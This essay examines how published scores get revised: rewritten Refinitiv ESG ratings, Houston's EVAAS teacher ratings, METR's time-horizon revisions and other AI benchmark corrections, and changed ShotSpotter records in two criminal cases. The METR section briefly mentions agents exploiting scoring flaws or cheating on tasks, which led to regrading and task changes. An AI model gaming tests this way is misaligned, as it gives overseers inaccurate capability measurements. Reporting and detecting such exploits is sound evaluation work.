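| Firm | Score for 2016, as published in 2017 | Score for 2016, as rewritten in 2020 | Share return in the year after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 2% |
| B | 70 | 65 | 10% |
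| C | 45 | 60 | 12% |
| D | 40 | 25 | 0% |

An investor who followed the strategy in 2017 bought A and B and earned 6%, the average of 2% and 10%. The two firms she rejected also returned 6% on average, so the scores did not help her. An analyst who runs the backtest in 2021 finds the rewritten scores in the database and selects B and C. His test shows a return of 11%, against 1% for A and D, and he concludes that ESG investing pays. But an investor in 2017 could not have used C's score of 60, which did not exist until 2020.

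Rewriting past scores biases a backtest systematically only if the changes are connected to returns. If the ratings firm had changed the scores at random, the backtest would still be wrong, but it would be as likely to make the strategy look worse as better. Berg and colleagues found that firms whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get higher environmental and social scores for that year in the rewritten data. They found no such pattern for governance, where measures such as board independence leave less room for judgement.

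The researchers suggest a commercial motive. Investors pay for ESG ratings, and a rating that seems to predict returns is easier to sell. The suspicion is reasonable, but the statistics can't show what anyone at Refinitiv intended. The connection they found also doesn't fully explain their main result, because it is with returns in the same year as the score, while their main test concerns returns in a later period.

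The 2018 copy was itself an imperfect record of what investors had seen. Thomson Reuters, which then owned the ratings, introduced this version of the overall score in 2017 and filled in the earlier years afterwards. Nobody could have used it to pick shares in 2012, and the researchers acknowledge that look-ahead bias affects the 2018 copy too. They compared an older set of recalculated scores with a newer one. A true test would need the scores that subscribers could see in each year from 2011 onwards.

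### Changes without notice, and the company's reply

The announced change of method doesn't fully explain why no score from September 2018 was the same in September 2020. Berg and colleagues also had a copy from February 2020, before the new method took effect. In that copy, all but 85 of the 29,658 firm-years already had scores at least slightly different from those of September 2018.

The clearest evidence of unannounced changes comes from two downloads made six weeks apart, on 9 February and 23 March 2021. Refinitiv announced no change of method between those dates, yet 86% of the scores for 2011 to 2017 were different. Most of the changes were small, and each of the high and low groups the researchers examined kept at least 98% of its firm-years. A few firms' scores changed drastically. The average score of Petropavlovsk, a mining company, for 2011 to 2016 fell from 30.8 to 6.9. Small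 changes also add up. Between September 2020 and March 2021, more than 5% of the firm-years in the top tenth changed.

In March 2020 Refinitiv told users that scores would become "definitive" after a cut-off date and would then not change, even if a company corrected its data. Scores for the 2017 fiscal year were due to become definitive on 30 June 2020. In February 2021 Refinitiv loosened the rule, so that only scores more than five years old were definitive. Scores for the earliest years in the sample should have been definitive even under the looser rule, but the researchers found changes in those too.

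In Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*, a Refinitiv spokesperson said it was "patently false" that the company had made changes "in a secret and blackbox manner". Starting in 2019, the spokesperson said, Refinitiv had held formal meetings about the new scores, and many clients had taken part.

The spokesperson's published answer is a fair defence of the 2020 revision, but it did not deal with the changes of February and March 2021, which are the stronger part of the case against the company. The study itself described the 2020 revision as announced. A press release from MIT Sloan (2022), the business school where Berg works, was less careful. It referred to "unannounced and unexplained changes" and gave the comparison of 2018 with 2020 as its example, although the announced revision fell between those dates.

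Liang (2021) defends those changes on more technical grounds in *Discussion of “Rewriting History II”*, pointing out that percentile ranks have to change whenever Refinitiv adds companies to the database. A firm that ranked tenth out of 100 may rank twelfth out of 110 even if its own data hasn't changed. Liang asks whether "recalibrating" would be a better word than "rewriting".

This would explain why 86% of the scores changed between February and March 2021, even though the underlying data changed for only 6% of firm-years. Berg and colleagues read the gap as a sign that Refinitiv was altering the way it combined the data, which outsiders find hard to check. But if scores are ranks, new companies and a few corrected figures could also shift most of the other scores slightly. Refinitiv could settle the question by recalculating the ranks for a fixed set of companies and publishing the differences.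 Liang's explanation does not account for the link with share returns, and he agrees that ratings firms have an incentive to make their scores look useful. He suggests that the real test is whether the 2020 scores predict returns from 2021 onwards.

Some changes to the underlying data were probably improvements. Between November 2019 and February 2021, Refinitiv added, changed or deleted 44% of the annual figures for companies' direct carbon emissions. More than half of these changes filled in missing values. The recorded total for 2011 to 2017 rose 27%, from 24.4 to 31.0 billion tonnes.

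In January 2021 Refinitiv began to sell point-in-time data, which preserves each score as it stood on a given date. In the standard product, a changed annual figure "is overwritten", according to an accepted answer on LSEG's user forum. LSEG's *ESG solutions designed for quants and data scientists* (2024) lists point-in-time summary scores from 2017, but separate environmental, social and governance scores only from 2021. The main return test used the environmental and social scores for 2011 to 2017, so a researcher who wants to check it against older versions of those scores would need a saved copy, like the one from September 2018.

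### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District, the largest in Texas, rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. The model estimates how much a teacher adds to pupils' progress by comparing the growth in those pupils' test scores with the average growth across the state for the same grade or course. The district then sorted teachers into five rating categories.

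A teacher could lose her job over a low rating. *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), the court opinion on the system, describes a district goal of retaining no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective. Between 20% and 26% of them left in each of three school years. The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone for a low score alone, but Judge Smith cited termination letters that listed insufficient growth in value-added scores as the reason.

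The district admitted that SAS could miscalculate a score, for instance because of a data-entry error, but it would not promptly correct one. It told teachers in a list of frequently asked questions that changing one teacher's information would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay SAS a second time, and the new run had "the potential to change all other teachers' reports". The opinion does not describe a particular teacher whose request the district turned down.

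An invented and much simplified example shows the effect on other teachers. A district has three teachers, and each teacher's score is the growth of her pupils minus the average for all three. A clerk has entered the wrong test results for Clark's class, so her pupils' gain is recorded as 5 points instead of 11.

| Teacher | Growth as first recorded | First score (average growth 9) | Correct growth | New score (average growth 11) |
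|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 12 | +3 | 12 | +1 |
| Brown | 10 | +1 | 10 | −1 |
| Clark | 5 | −4 | 11 | 0 |

The correction raises the score of Clark, who was never a weak teacher. It also moves Brown from above average to below average, although nothing changed in his classroom or his file. His first score was too high because the error in Clark's score had pulled the average down. Liang described the same mechanism for ESG scores, where adding a company to the database can change the ranks of all the others.

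The effect is large with three teachers, but with 3,000 the same six-point correction would move the average by only 0.002 points. Even a shift that small could change the rating of a teacher close to a cut-off, because districts turn scores into ratings at fixed points. Houston defined ineffective teachers as those with a score below −2.00. An expert for the teachers observed that −2.01 and −1.99 do not differ in any meaningful way, yet they lead to different ratings. Some errors also affect a second teacher directly. If the file credits a group of pupils to the wrong teacher, the correction has to move their results from one teacher to another.

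Smith called this the "house-of-cards fragility" of the system. Neither he nor the district measured how much one correction would change other scores, and the change was probably very small for most teachers. He was still right about his main point, which was that if each score depends on all the others, a teacher who wants to check her own needs the data behind everyone else's.

### The ruling and the settlement

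The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district in 2014. They relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law. A teacher's right to keep her job during a contract counts as property, so before the district ends the contract, it must explain the reason in enough detail for her to show any error.

On 4 May 2017 Smith ruled that this claim could go ahead. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not reveal it even to the district. The district did not check the scores, and it conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score. The teachers' expert had also tried and failed, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher had. Smith concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

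Smith relied on a 1982 case in which the Federal Aviation Administration had dismissed two air traffic controllers after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. According to Courthouse News's report on the Houston ruling, an appeals court overturned the dismissals because the laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. The court thought a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough because it could not show whether someone had mixed up these particular samples. Smith thought general information about EVAAS was inadequate for the same reason.

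The district argued that the teachers could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but wrote that if a public employer bases dismissals on a secret calculation that nobody can check, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone.

Smith refused to decide the claim in the district's favour without a trial, but he made no final finding that the district broke the law and did not order it to re-run or correct any score. He treated a score as accurate if it was calculated by the vendor's own method from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether that method measures good teaching. The Constitution allows a government to use a "blunt" tool as long as it has some rational connection to its purpose, and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with pupils' progress on tests. Smith also rejected the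 claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

The case ended in a settlement. According to the union's account, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge her score. It also agreed to form a panel with teachers to advise on appraisals and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already let its contract with SAS end in 2016. The settlement did not forbid value-added scores outright, so a district with a transparent method could in principle still use them. It also did not require a way to correct a wrong score without changing the others.

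### Announced, unannounced and refused revisions

An announcement gives people a chance to protect themselves. Refinitiv's subscribers had a month's notice of the 2020 revision, enough time to download the old scores. Gray could at least find out from Zillow's help page why his chart had changed. But an announcement does not preserve the old data. A researcher who subscribed to Refinitiv in 2021 could read the press release but not see the earlier scores. The publisher could solve this with little effort by keeping the old series available and marking it as superseded, instead of overwriting it.

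If changes to past scores aren't announced, people have no reason to save a copy or even suspect a problem. Two analysts who download "the scores for 2015" six weeks apart may get different results and each suspect the other of a mistake, even if every change was an innocent adjustment of the ranks. Dustyn Lanz, an adviser on ESG investing, told Wealth Professional that undisclosed changes to historical scores would be "indefensible". For automatic adjustments, a version date on each download and a list of what changed and why would be enough for most users, and a weekly press release would be excessive.

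Houston's refusal to recalculate had one real advantage, since nobody's score changed after the fact. A teacher rated effective can reasonably object if she learns months later that correcting a clerk's mistake at another school has changed her rating to ineffective. But all the harm fell on the teacher with the wrong score, who could lose her job over it. The refusal would be easier to defend if the officials who decide on dismissals were free to disregard a doubtful score, but Smith found that hard to believe, given the district's targets.

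The district had options beyond the two it described. It could have corrected the one teacher's score and left the comparison figures as they were. In the example, Clark's correct growth of 11 minus the original average of 9 gives her +2, and Adams and Brown keep their scores. That is slightly too high for Clark, who is exactly average, but with thousands of teachers the difference would almost disappear. The district could also have recalculated every score, used the new scores from then on, and promised not to dismiss anyone because of a revision to a past year. It is unclear whether SAS's software allowed the first option, since EVAAS is far more complicated than the example. Publishers of AI test scores face a similar choice when they find faulty questions.

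LSEG has since taken a different approach with its new ESG scores, which begin with the 2022 fiscal year. In its regulatory disclosures, LSEG explains that many firms did not consistently report on newer topics such as biodiversity before then, so there is too little comparable data. In 2020, by contrast, Refinitiv applied its stricter treatment of unreported data as far back as 2011.

The recalculated history is short, and A-Team Insight, which covers financial data, notes that three to four years may be too few for a thorough backtest. Analysts who need a longer history must use the old scores for the earlier period and the new ones afterwards. Because the two measure somewhat different things, a firm's score may jump at the switch even though its conduct has not changed, the problem that recalculation is supposed to remove.

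## AI benchmark results that were revised after publication

A benchmark is a set of tasks used to compare AI models. The organisations that run benchmarks sometimes change old scores after finding errors, such as a wrong answer key or a mistake in the formula that turns passes into a headline figure. These errors can affect a score even though it may look more permanent than an estimated home value, since it records tasks a model has already attempted. By the time a score is corrected, people may have based a forecast or a safety policy on the old number.

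### Three ways to revise a result

If only the grading was wrong, testers can regrade the stored runs. To do so, they need the answers themselves or, for an agent, the files it produced and a log of its steps, because a record that says only "fail" isn't enough. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, regrades some runs before it publishes any results. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that software and staff flag runs in which an agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. Several people then review those runs and decide the final score.

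If a task itself changes, the old answers were to a different question, so testers have to run the old model again. They need that model in working order and the original prompts, tools and connecting software. This is often impossible because providers retire old models.

If the fault is in the statistics, testers can keep every recorded pass and fail and redo the calculation. They need the individual results, the task data used in the formula, and the code, but not the model or its answers. Outsiders can do this too if the data is public. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's figures for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with different statistical methods.

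### METR's time horizon and the new tasks of January 2026

METR's best-known figure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. "Length" means how long a skilled person needs for the task, and the model itself is usually much faster. The present suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anything from one second to more than 20 hours. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

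chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the AI model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Because h comes from a fitted curve, it can change when METR changes the tasks or the fitting method, even though the AI model is the same.

In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. At the end of January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the figure to 320 minutes. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. Tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the rest. It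 had also switched from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute.

To separate the two changes, METR ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software and got 270 minutes. The new software therefore lowered the result by 19 minutes, and the new tasks raised it by 50. This split is rough, because results vary by chance from run to run, and the confidence interval around the 270 was 106 to 1,258 minutes.

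| Model | Horizon on the original suite (minutes) | Horizon in Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for the oldest models fell and those for the newest rose, which made the trend line steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on the original suite, and every 89 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things, and the 289-minute estimate was not an error.

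METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had a value on the original suite. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. The trend line from 2019 therefore combines old values for those three models with new values for the others, and METR marks the three points in a different colour. The doubling time on this combined line stayed at 196 days.

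METR handled this revision well. In its announcement, it listed the old and new values side by side and gave the reasons for the change, and it published the data behind both sets of values. METR still offers Time Horizon 1.0 on its results page next to 1.1, which it marks as "current". Refinitiv, by contrast, overwrote the old figures in its standard ESG database.

### The correction of March 2026

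On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting, which it explained in a technical note on 20 March (METR, 2026). The software should have chosen the h and slope β that best matched each model's results, but it had also applied a penalty that grew with the square of β, making every curve slightly too shallow. Although such penalties, known as regularisation, are used to keep a fit from becoming extreme, METR conceded that pulling the slope towards zero was "not well motivated" here.

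A shallow curve gives a strong model too long a horizon. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to show where it begins to fail. With β at 1, the curve falls to 50% at 8 hours. With β at 0.8, it does so at 11.3 hours, although the model's success rate on the two-hour tasks is the same. For a weak model, most of the evidence comes from tasks it fails, and a shallow curve makes the horizon too short.

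Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 only eleven days before the correction, and that model's corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. The correction probably had little effect on the trend. For example, a horizon that doubles eight times in two years doubles every 91 days. Cutting the last value by 20% removes about a third of one doubling and lengthens the doubling time to 95 days. By comparison, the new tasks in January had changed the doubling time by 20 days.

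METR disclosed the mistake, but a reader has to look in several places to understand it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a "modelling error correction" and links to an announcement on X. The log on the results page has one line about it, without the size or direction of the change. The note of 20 March has both, and a chart of the old and corrected values for all models. It also gives the strength of the penalty, so anyone with METR's public data and code should be able to reproduce the mistaken values.

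METR kept the version label, however. The January value for Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, and the corrected value are both labeled Time Horizon 1.1, so someone who finds "TH1.1" beside a number in a report can't tell whether it comes from before or after the fix. A label such as "1.1.1", or the date of the fit, would be enough to distinguish them.

Old values also remain in places that nobody thinks to update. In August 2026, the questions and answers on METR's results page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of "around 2 hours and 17 minutes". That matches the estimate from the original suite. It is far below January's 214 minutes, and a 20% cut would not explain the gap. Other people's accounts can be even less accurate. METR found that the penalty had inflated the strongest models' horizons and that reasonable alternative curves would lower them by up to 35%, but a blog post by the software company MindStudio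 claims that the penalty had pulled horizons down and that a better fit would raise them by about 35%.

### Revisions that METR could have made

The note of 20 March also recalculates the same figures in many other defensible ways. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have been trained on them. Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's figure from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the drop comes almost entirely from a few research tasks that this model does especially well on.

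The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Allowing for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR has little confidence in the size of that effect.

Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell by a quarter, from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The failures on easy tasks had forced the fitted curve to be shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply.

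METR published these figures as tests of the method and did not replace its main results with them. That seems right, since a publisher that adopted every reasonable improvement would change its whole history every few months. Most of the alternative figures also fall within the confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. In a METR (2026) note, a main author on the original time horizon paper wrote that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

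Fithian's refit changes what the trend means more than a 20% correction does. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that the rapid growth in those years overstates how much they improved.

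### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 with a paper that gave the best score by a leading model as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The paper's April revision gives the best launch score as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The two figures don't show whether somebody rescored old runs, ran a model again or added a result, so anyone who cites the launch score has to say which version of the paper it comes from.

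On 12 June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. Epoch calls the corrected set "v2", a sign to readers that its scores should not be compared directly with earlier ones.

Removing problems from a benchmark can by itself change a model's score. A model that solved 20 of 50 problems scored 40%. If it had failed all seven of the problems missing from the revised set, it now scores 47% without having solved any more. Correcting the answer key can also change a score, because a model may have given the right answer and been marked wrong because the key was faulty. Regrading the model's stored answers fixes this. If a problem's wording was wrong, the only way to find out what the old model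 would have scored is to run it again on the corrected problem.

### Forecasts and thresholds that depend on the number

Extrapolating a trend magnifies small revisions. Starting from Opus 4.5's original 289 minutes and doubling every 109 days gives a horizon of about 49 hours a year later. Starting from the revised 320 minutes and doubling every 89 days gives about 93 hours. Both projections cover the same models, and most of the gap comes from the shorter doubling time. Forecasters base large conclusions on such trends. For example, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that models will pass broadly human-level ability in 2028 or 2029.

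A forecast also needs a version label so that readers can check it later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member describes a forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The forecast started from a horizon of "about five hours" for Opus 4.5, which fits both 289 and 320 minutes. The rounding is harmless, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present suite, so checking the forecast reliably would require different tasks from those used for the starting figure.

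METR published a further update on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. New tasks changed GPT-5's horizon by 55% in January, so putting values from the new plot on the same line as Time Horizon 1.1 values requires first checking which tasks each is based on.

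Some of the new results will also be harder to revise. In one task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. That task has no answer key to correct, so anyone who wanted to rescore the results later would need the designs and the reviewers' reasons.

Company policies can also depend on a revised number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Nobody had found a mistake in the earlier figure, which lies within METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

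Even so, a rule that took effect at 1.8 would have applied under one figure but not the other. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks, on her reading of the report, that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Outsiders can't examine her judgement the way they can examine METR's time horizons, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

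## A gunshot alert whose label and address changed: the Michael Williams case

Michael Williams spent nearly a year in a Chicago jail on a murder charge that rested partly on ShotSpotter, a commercial system that detects gunfire and alerts the police. His lawyers found that a person at the company had changed the system's first label for the sound from firework to gunshot, and that a report from months later gave a street address about a mile from the one in the original alert. News outlets then reported that the company had moved the location to match the case against Williams. The original alert had been kept, and it showed that the location had barely changed despite the different address, but not whether the sound was a gunshot.

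### How a noise becomes an alert

The company, then called ShotSpotter and now SoundThinking, puts microphones on light poles and similar structures, typically 15 to 20 per square mile. They record sounds that start abruptly and fade quickly, and send the recordings to a central hub. An algorithm classifies each sound and calculates where it came from. An employee then reviews the result, and the police receive an alert if the employee judges the sound to be gunfire. The company says the whole process takes less than 60 seconds. This outline comes from *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023). Max, a critic of the system, heads forensic science at the Cook County public defender's office and was one of Williams's lawyers, but he relies largely on the company's own descriptions for the basic steps.

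The location comes from differences in arrival time. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone records a bang half a second before another, the source was about 170 metres closer to the first. The places that fit that description form a curve on a map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source should lie where the two cross. Extra microphones help check the result. In streets with tall buildings, a microphone may record an echo instead of the direct sound, which makes the timing wrong.

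Classifying the sound is less exact, because fireworks, backfiring cars and nail guns also have a sharp onset, as gunfire does. Max points out that nobody outside the company knows how the algorithm distinguishes gunfire from these other sounds.

If a case goes to court, an engineer analyses the recordings again and writes a detailed forensic report. The company told the trade publication IPVM that the fast alert may not report every shot in a burst, while the later analysis would. So a difference between the alert and the report is not in itself a sign of tampering.

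### The alert of May 2020 and the later report

On 31 May 2020, during a night of protests and unrest, somebody shot 25-year-old Safarian Herring while he was riding in Williams's car. Williams took him to hospital, where he died two days later. Police concluded that Williams had shot him inside the car, but Williams said the bullet had come in through an open window.

| Date | What happened | Location on record |
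|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2020 | The algorithm labels a sound as a firework. A reviewer changes the label to gunfire, within a minute according to the company, and the police receive an alert | Map and coordinates near South Stony Island Avenue and East 63rd Street; street address 5700 South Lake Shore Drive |
| 28 August 2020 | Police arrest Williams | The same |
| 8 February 2021 | The company issues its detailed forensic report | Coordinates about 23 metres from the first ones; street address on South Stony Island |
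| July 2021 | A judge dismisses the charges at the prosecutors' request | The same |

The company says the two addresses differ because the coordinates fell inside Jackson Park, a large park whose single official address is about a mile from where the sensors had placed the sound. The alert gave the park's official address, and the later report gave the street at the sensors' location for the sound.

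The first address was therefore wrong, and correcting it was reasonable, because an officer who followed it without looking at the map would have gone to the wrong place. But anyone who compared only the two addresses would see that they were a mile apart and that the second was close to where a camera had recorded Williams's car. A note beside the new address, giving the old one and the reason for the change, would have explained the difference. The two sets of coordinates were only 23 metres apart. Sound covers that distance in about 0.07 seconds, so a slightly different reading of the arrival times could account for the gap.

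### The accusation and the corrections

According to ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client*, Williams's public defenders said in a court motion that one analyst had reclassified the sound and that another had changed the "location coordinates" from South Lake Shore Drive to South Stony Island Drive. The company agrees that a reviewer changed the label but denies that anyone moved the coordinates.

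The online magazine Vice repeated the claim about coordinates on 26 July 2021. On 19 August the Associated Press reported that an engineer had changed the "address", and included the company's explanation. That wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that the measured location had changed too.

The company later gave the news agency a copy of the full alert. In a clarification on 5 March 2022, the Associated Press (2022) explained that the street address had changed, while the maps and coordinates in both documents "remained around the same intersection".

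The alert is strong evidence on this point because it predates any case against Williams. When the company issued it, the police had only just received word of a possible shooting, so nobody could have chosen those coordinates to match footage that investigators later linked to him. If the company had kept only the corrected report, it could have asserted this but not proved it. The defence would have had no record of the first address and no reason to ask about it.

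By then ShotSpotter had sued Vice for defamation in Delaware. ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022) lists six publications, including the Associated Press, that had corrected or retracted their accounts since January. Some of these corrections understated what had changed. The technology site The Register wrote that neither the coordinates nor the address was "changed at any time", but the address did change. The law review of the University of Illinois at Chicago referred to "the same GPS coordinates", but they differed by 23 metres, although that difference has no bearing on the accusation.

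Vice's lawyer replied that the difference between "coordinates" and "address" did not alter the gist of the story, and that Vice had never reported that ShotSpotter framed Williams. The first point is hard to accept, because a changed address could come from a quirk of the city's address list, while changed coordinates would mean that someone had replaced the measurement. According to ABA Journal, Vice eventually updated its story to say that both documents identified the same intersection.

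A judge dismissed the defamation suit in 2022, according to a headline collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 255*. The dismissal doesn't show that the original claim was true, since a publisher can be wrong without being liable. The database entry's title wrongly says that prosecutors used the audio to "convict" Williams, who never stood trial.

### What the alert left open

IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations* points out that the reviewer changed the label before the police had the alert, so the police could not have asked for the change. They never received the firework label, so from their side the system had reported gunfire from the start. The alert doesn't prove, however, that the reviewer was right to call the sound a gunshot.

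Some evidence suggests the reviewer was correct. Williams said somebody had fired a gun, and a camera had recorded his car near the place the sensors identified. But those facts come from outside the audio recording. They don't show what the reviewer heard that the algorithm missed, or whether another reviewer would have made the same choice.

### Why prosecutors dropped the evidence

Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence before the case ended, and the two sides explain this differently. The defence had asked for a hearing on whether the method was scientifically accepted. Jonathan Manes, a lawyer at the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights organisation that later represented Williams, told Vice that the hearing would have been the first time Illinois courts examined ShotSpotter's science and source code. On this account, prosecutors withdrew the evidence to avoid that examination.

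In March 2026, SoundThinking (2026) said it had contacted the prosecutors on its own initiative. It told them that the system is not designed to detect gunfire inside an enclosed vehicle and that the acoustic evidence did not support their theory of a shot fired in the car. The company believes this is why Williams was released, and says that his lawyers had the same recordings but failed to raise the issue.

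The accounts are compatible. Prosecutors had two good reasons to drop the evidence: they faced a difficult hearing over it, and its own supplier said it did not fit their theory of the case. According to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*, the company's contract with the Chicago police had already warned that in most cases the technology could not be relied on to detect gunshots inside vehicles or buildings.

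That warning made the alert potentially useful to the defence. If the microphones usually miss shots from inside a car, a shot they did detect is more likely to have come from outside, as Williams said. The inference is modest, because he also said a window was open.

How much the alert contributed to the prosecution is also in dispute. SoundThinking stresses that police arrested Williams nearly three months after the alert and that the arrest report did not mention ShotSpotter. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit*, calls the audio "critical evidence" in charging him. Both statements can be true, since arresting and charging are separate decisions.

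Williams sued the city, but not the company, in July 2022. He alleged that the police had misused unreliable technology and failed to pursue other leads, and he asked the court to stop Chicago from using the system. In March 2026 WTTW News reported that the case had ended with a $500,000 payment. Williams had accepted the city's offer of judgment, a formal offer to settle the case before trial. The judgment includes no finding that his claims were valid or that the city was responsible, so no court has ruled on how the police used the alert. Chicago had already switched the system off in September 2024.

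### Silvon Simmons and the fifth sound

In an earlier case in Rochester, New York, a ShotSpotter employee changed a label after a request from the police. Shortly after 9 p.m. on 1 April 2016, police officer Joseph Ferrigno chased Silvon Simmons down a driveway and fired four shots, three of which hit him. Ferrigno said that Simmons had fired first. Simmons said that he had no gun and was running away. The number of shots was crucial because a fifth shot, fired before the other four, would support Ferrigno's account.

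The U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2023), sets out how the company's record changed:

| Stage | Label | Shots counted | What led to the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection, 1 April 2016 | "Helicopter" | 3 | The system's own analysis; it sent the police no alert because a setting called "squelch mode" was on |
| Shortly before 1 a.m. on 2 April | "Multiple Gunshots" | 4 | An employee, Robert Bresler, changed the entry "per customer" |
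| Forensic report, about 8 April | "Multiple Gunshots" | 5 | A search of a longer stretch of audio, which the police had requested |

The request came from Mark Wiater of the Rochester police, who asked whether someone could listen to a longer portion of the audio "for additional shots". A ShotSpotter employee asked him how many shots there had been, but he did not answer. The company then found a fifth sound about two seconds before the other four.

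At the criminal trial in October 2017, Paul Greene, the engineer who had written the forensic report, testified that the police had asked for the search and that the count rose to five only after his analysis. The jury acquitted Simmons of attempted aggravated murder and most other charges, but convicted him of possessing a loaded gun. Officers had found a handgun a few feet from where he fell, though the DNA on it was not his. In February 2018 the trial judge set the conviction aside, ruling that he should have excluded both the recording and Greene's testimony that the sounds were gunshots. Prosecutors said they could not prove the gun charge without this evidence, and the judge dismissed the charge.

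Simmons then pursued a civil suit against the city, several officers and ShotSpotter. He alleged that the police and the company had conspired to add a false gunshot to the audio. The employees denied altering any audio or knowing how to. In September 2023 the federal court found no evidence of a conspiracy and removed ShotSpotter from the case. It held that the communications showed only that the company had cooperated with an investigation. Wiater's silence also counted against the alleged conspiracy, because people who had agreed to invent a fifth shot would presumably have agreed on the number.

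An honest analyst can still make a biased judgement. The police had told ShotSpotter that the requests concerned an "officer-involved shooting", and Wiater had asked the company specifically to look for additional shots. Someone who searches a recording for a further gunshot is more likely to hear an ambiguous noise as one. The company could reduce this risk by giving the clip to a second reviewer who doesn't know who asked for the check, or why.

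Simmons also pointed to inconsistent testimony about when the company found the extra sound. Bresler had emailed an audio file with all five sounds to the chief executive on 1 April, about a week before Greene's report. Greene may have meant only that the official count changed after his analysis. A log entry recording who found the extra sound and when would have settled the question.

In *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2024), the same federal court ruled on what the civil jury could hear. Both sides now accepted that the recording contained five sounds but disagreed about what had caused the first. The federal judge admitted the recording so that jurors could decide whether the first sound was a gunshot, although the state judge had concluded that a jury should not have heard the same recording. The federal judge allowed Greene to describe how he had prepared the report but not to give expert opinions,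 because the defendants had not named him as an expert.

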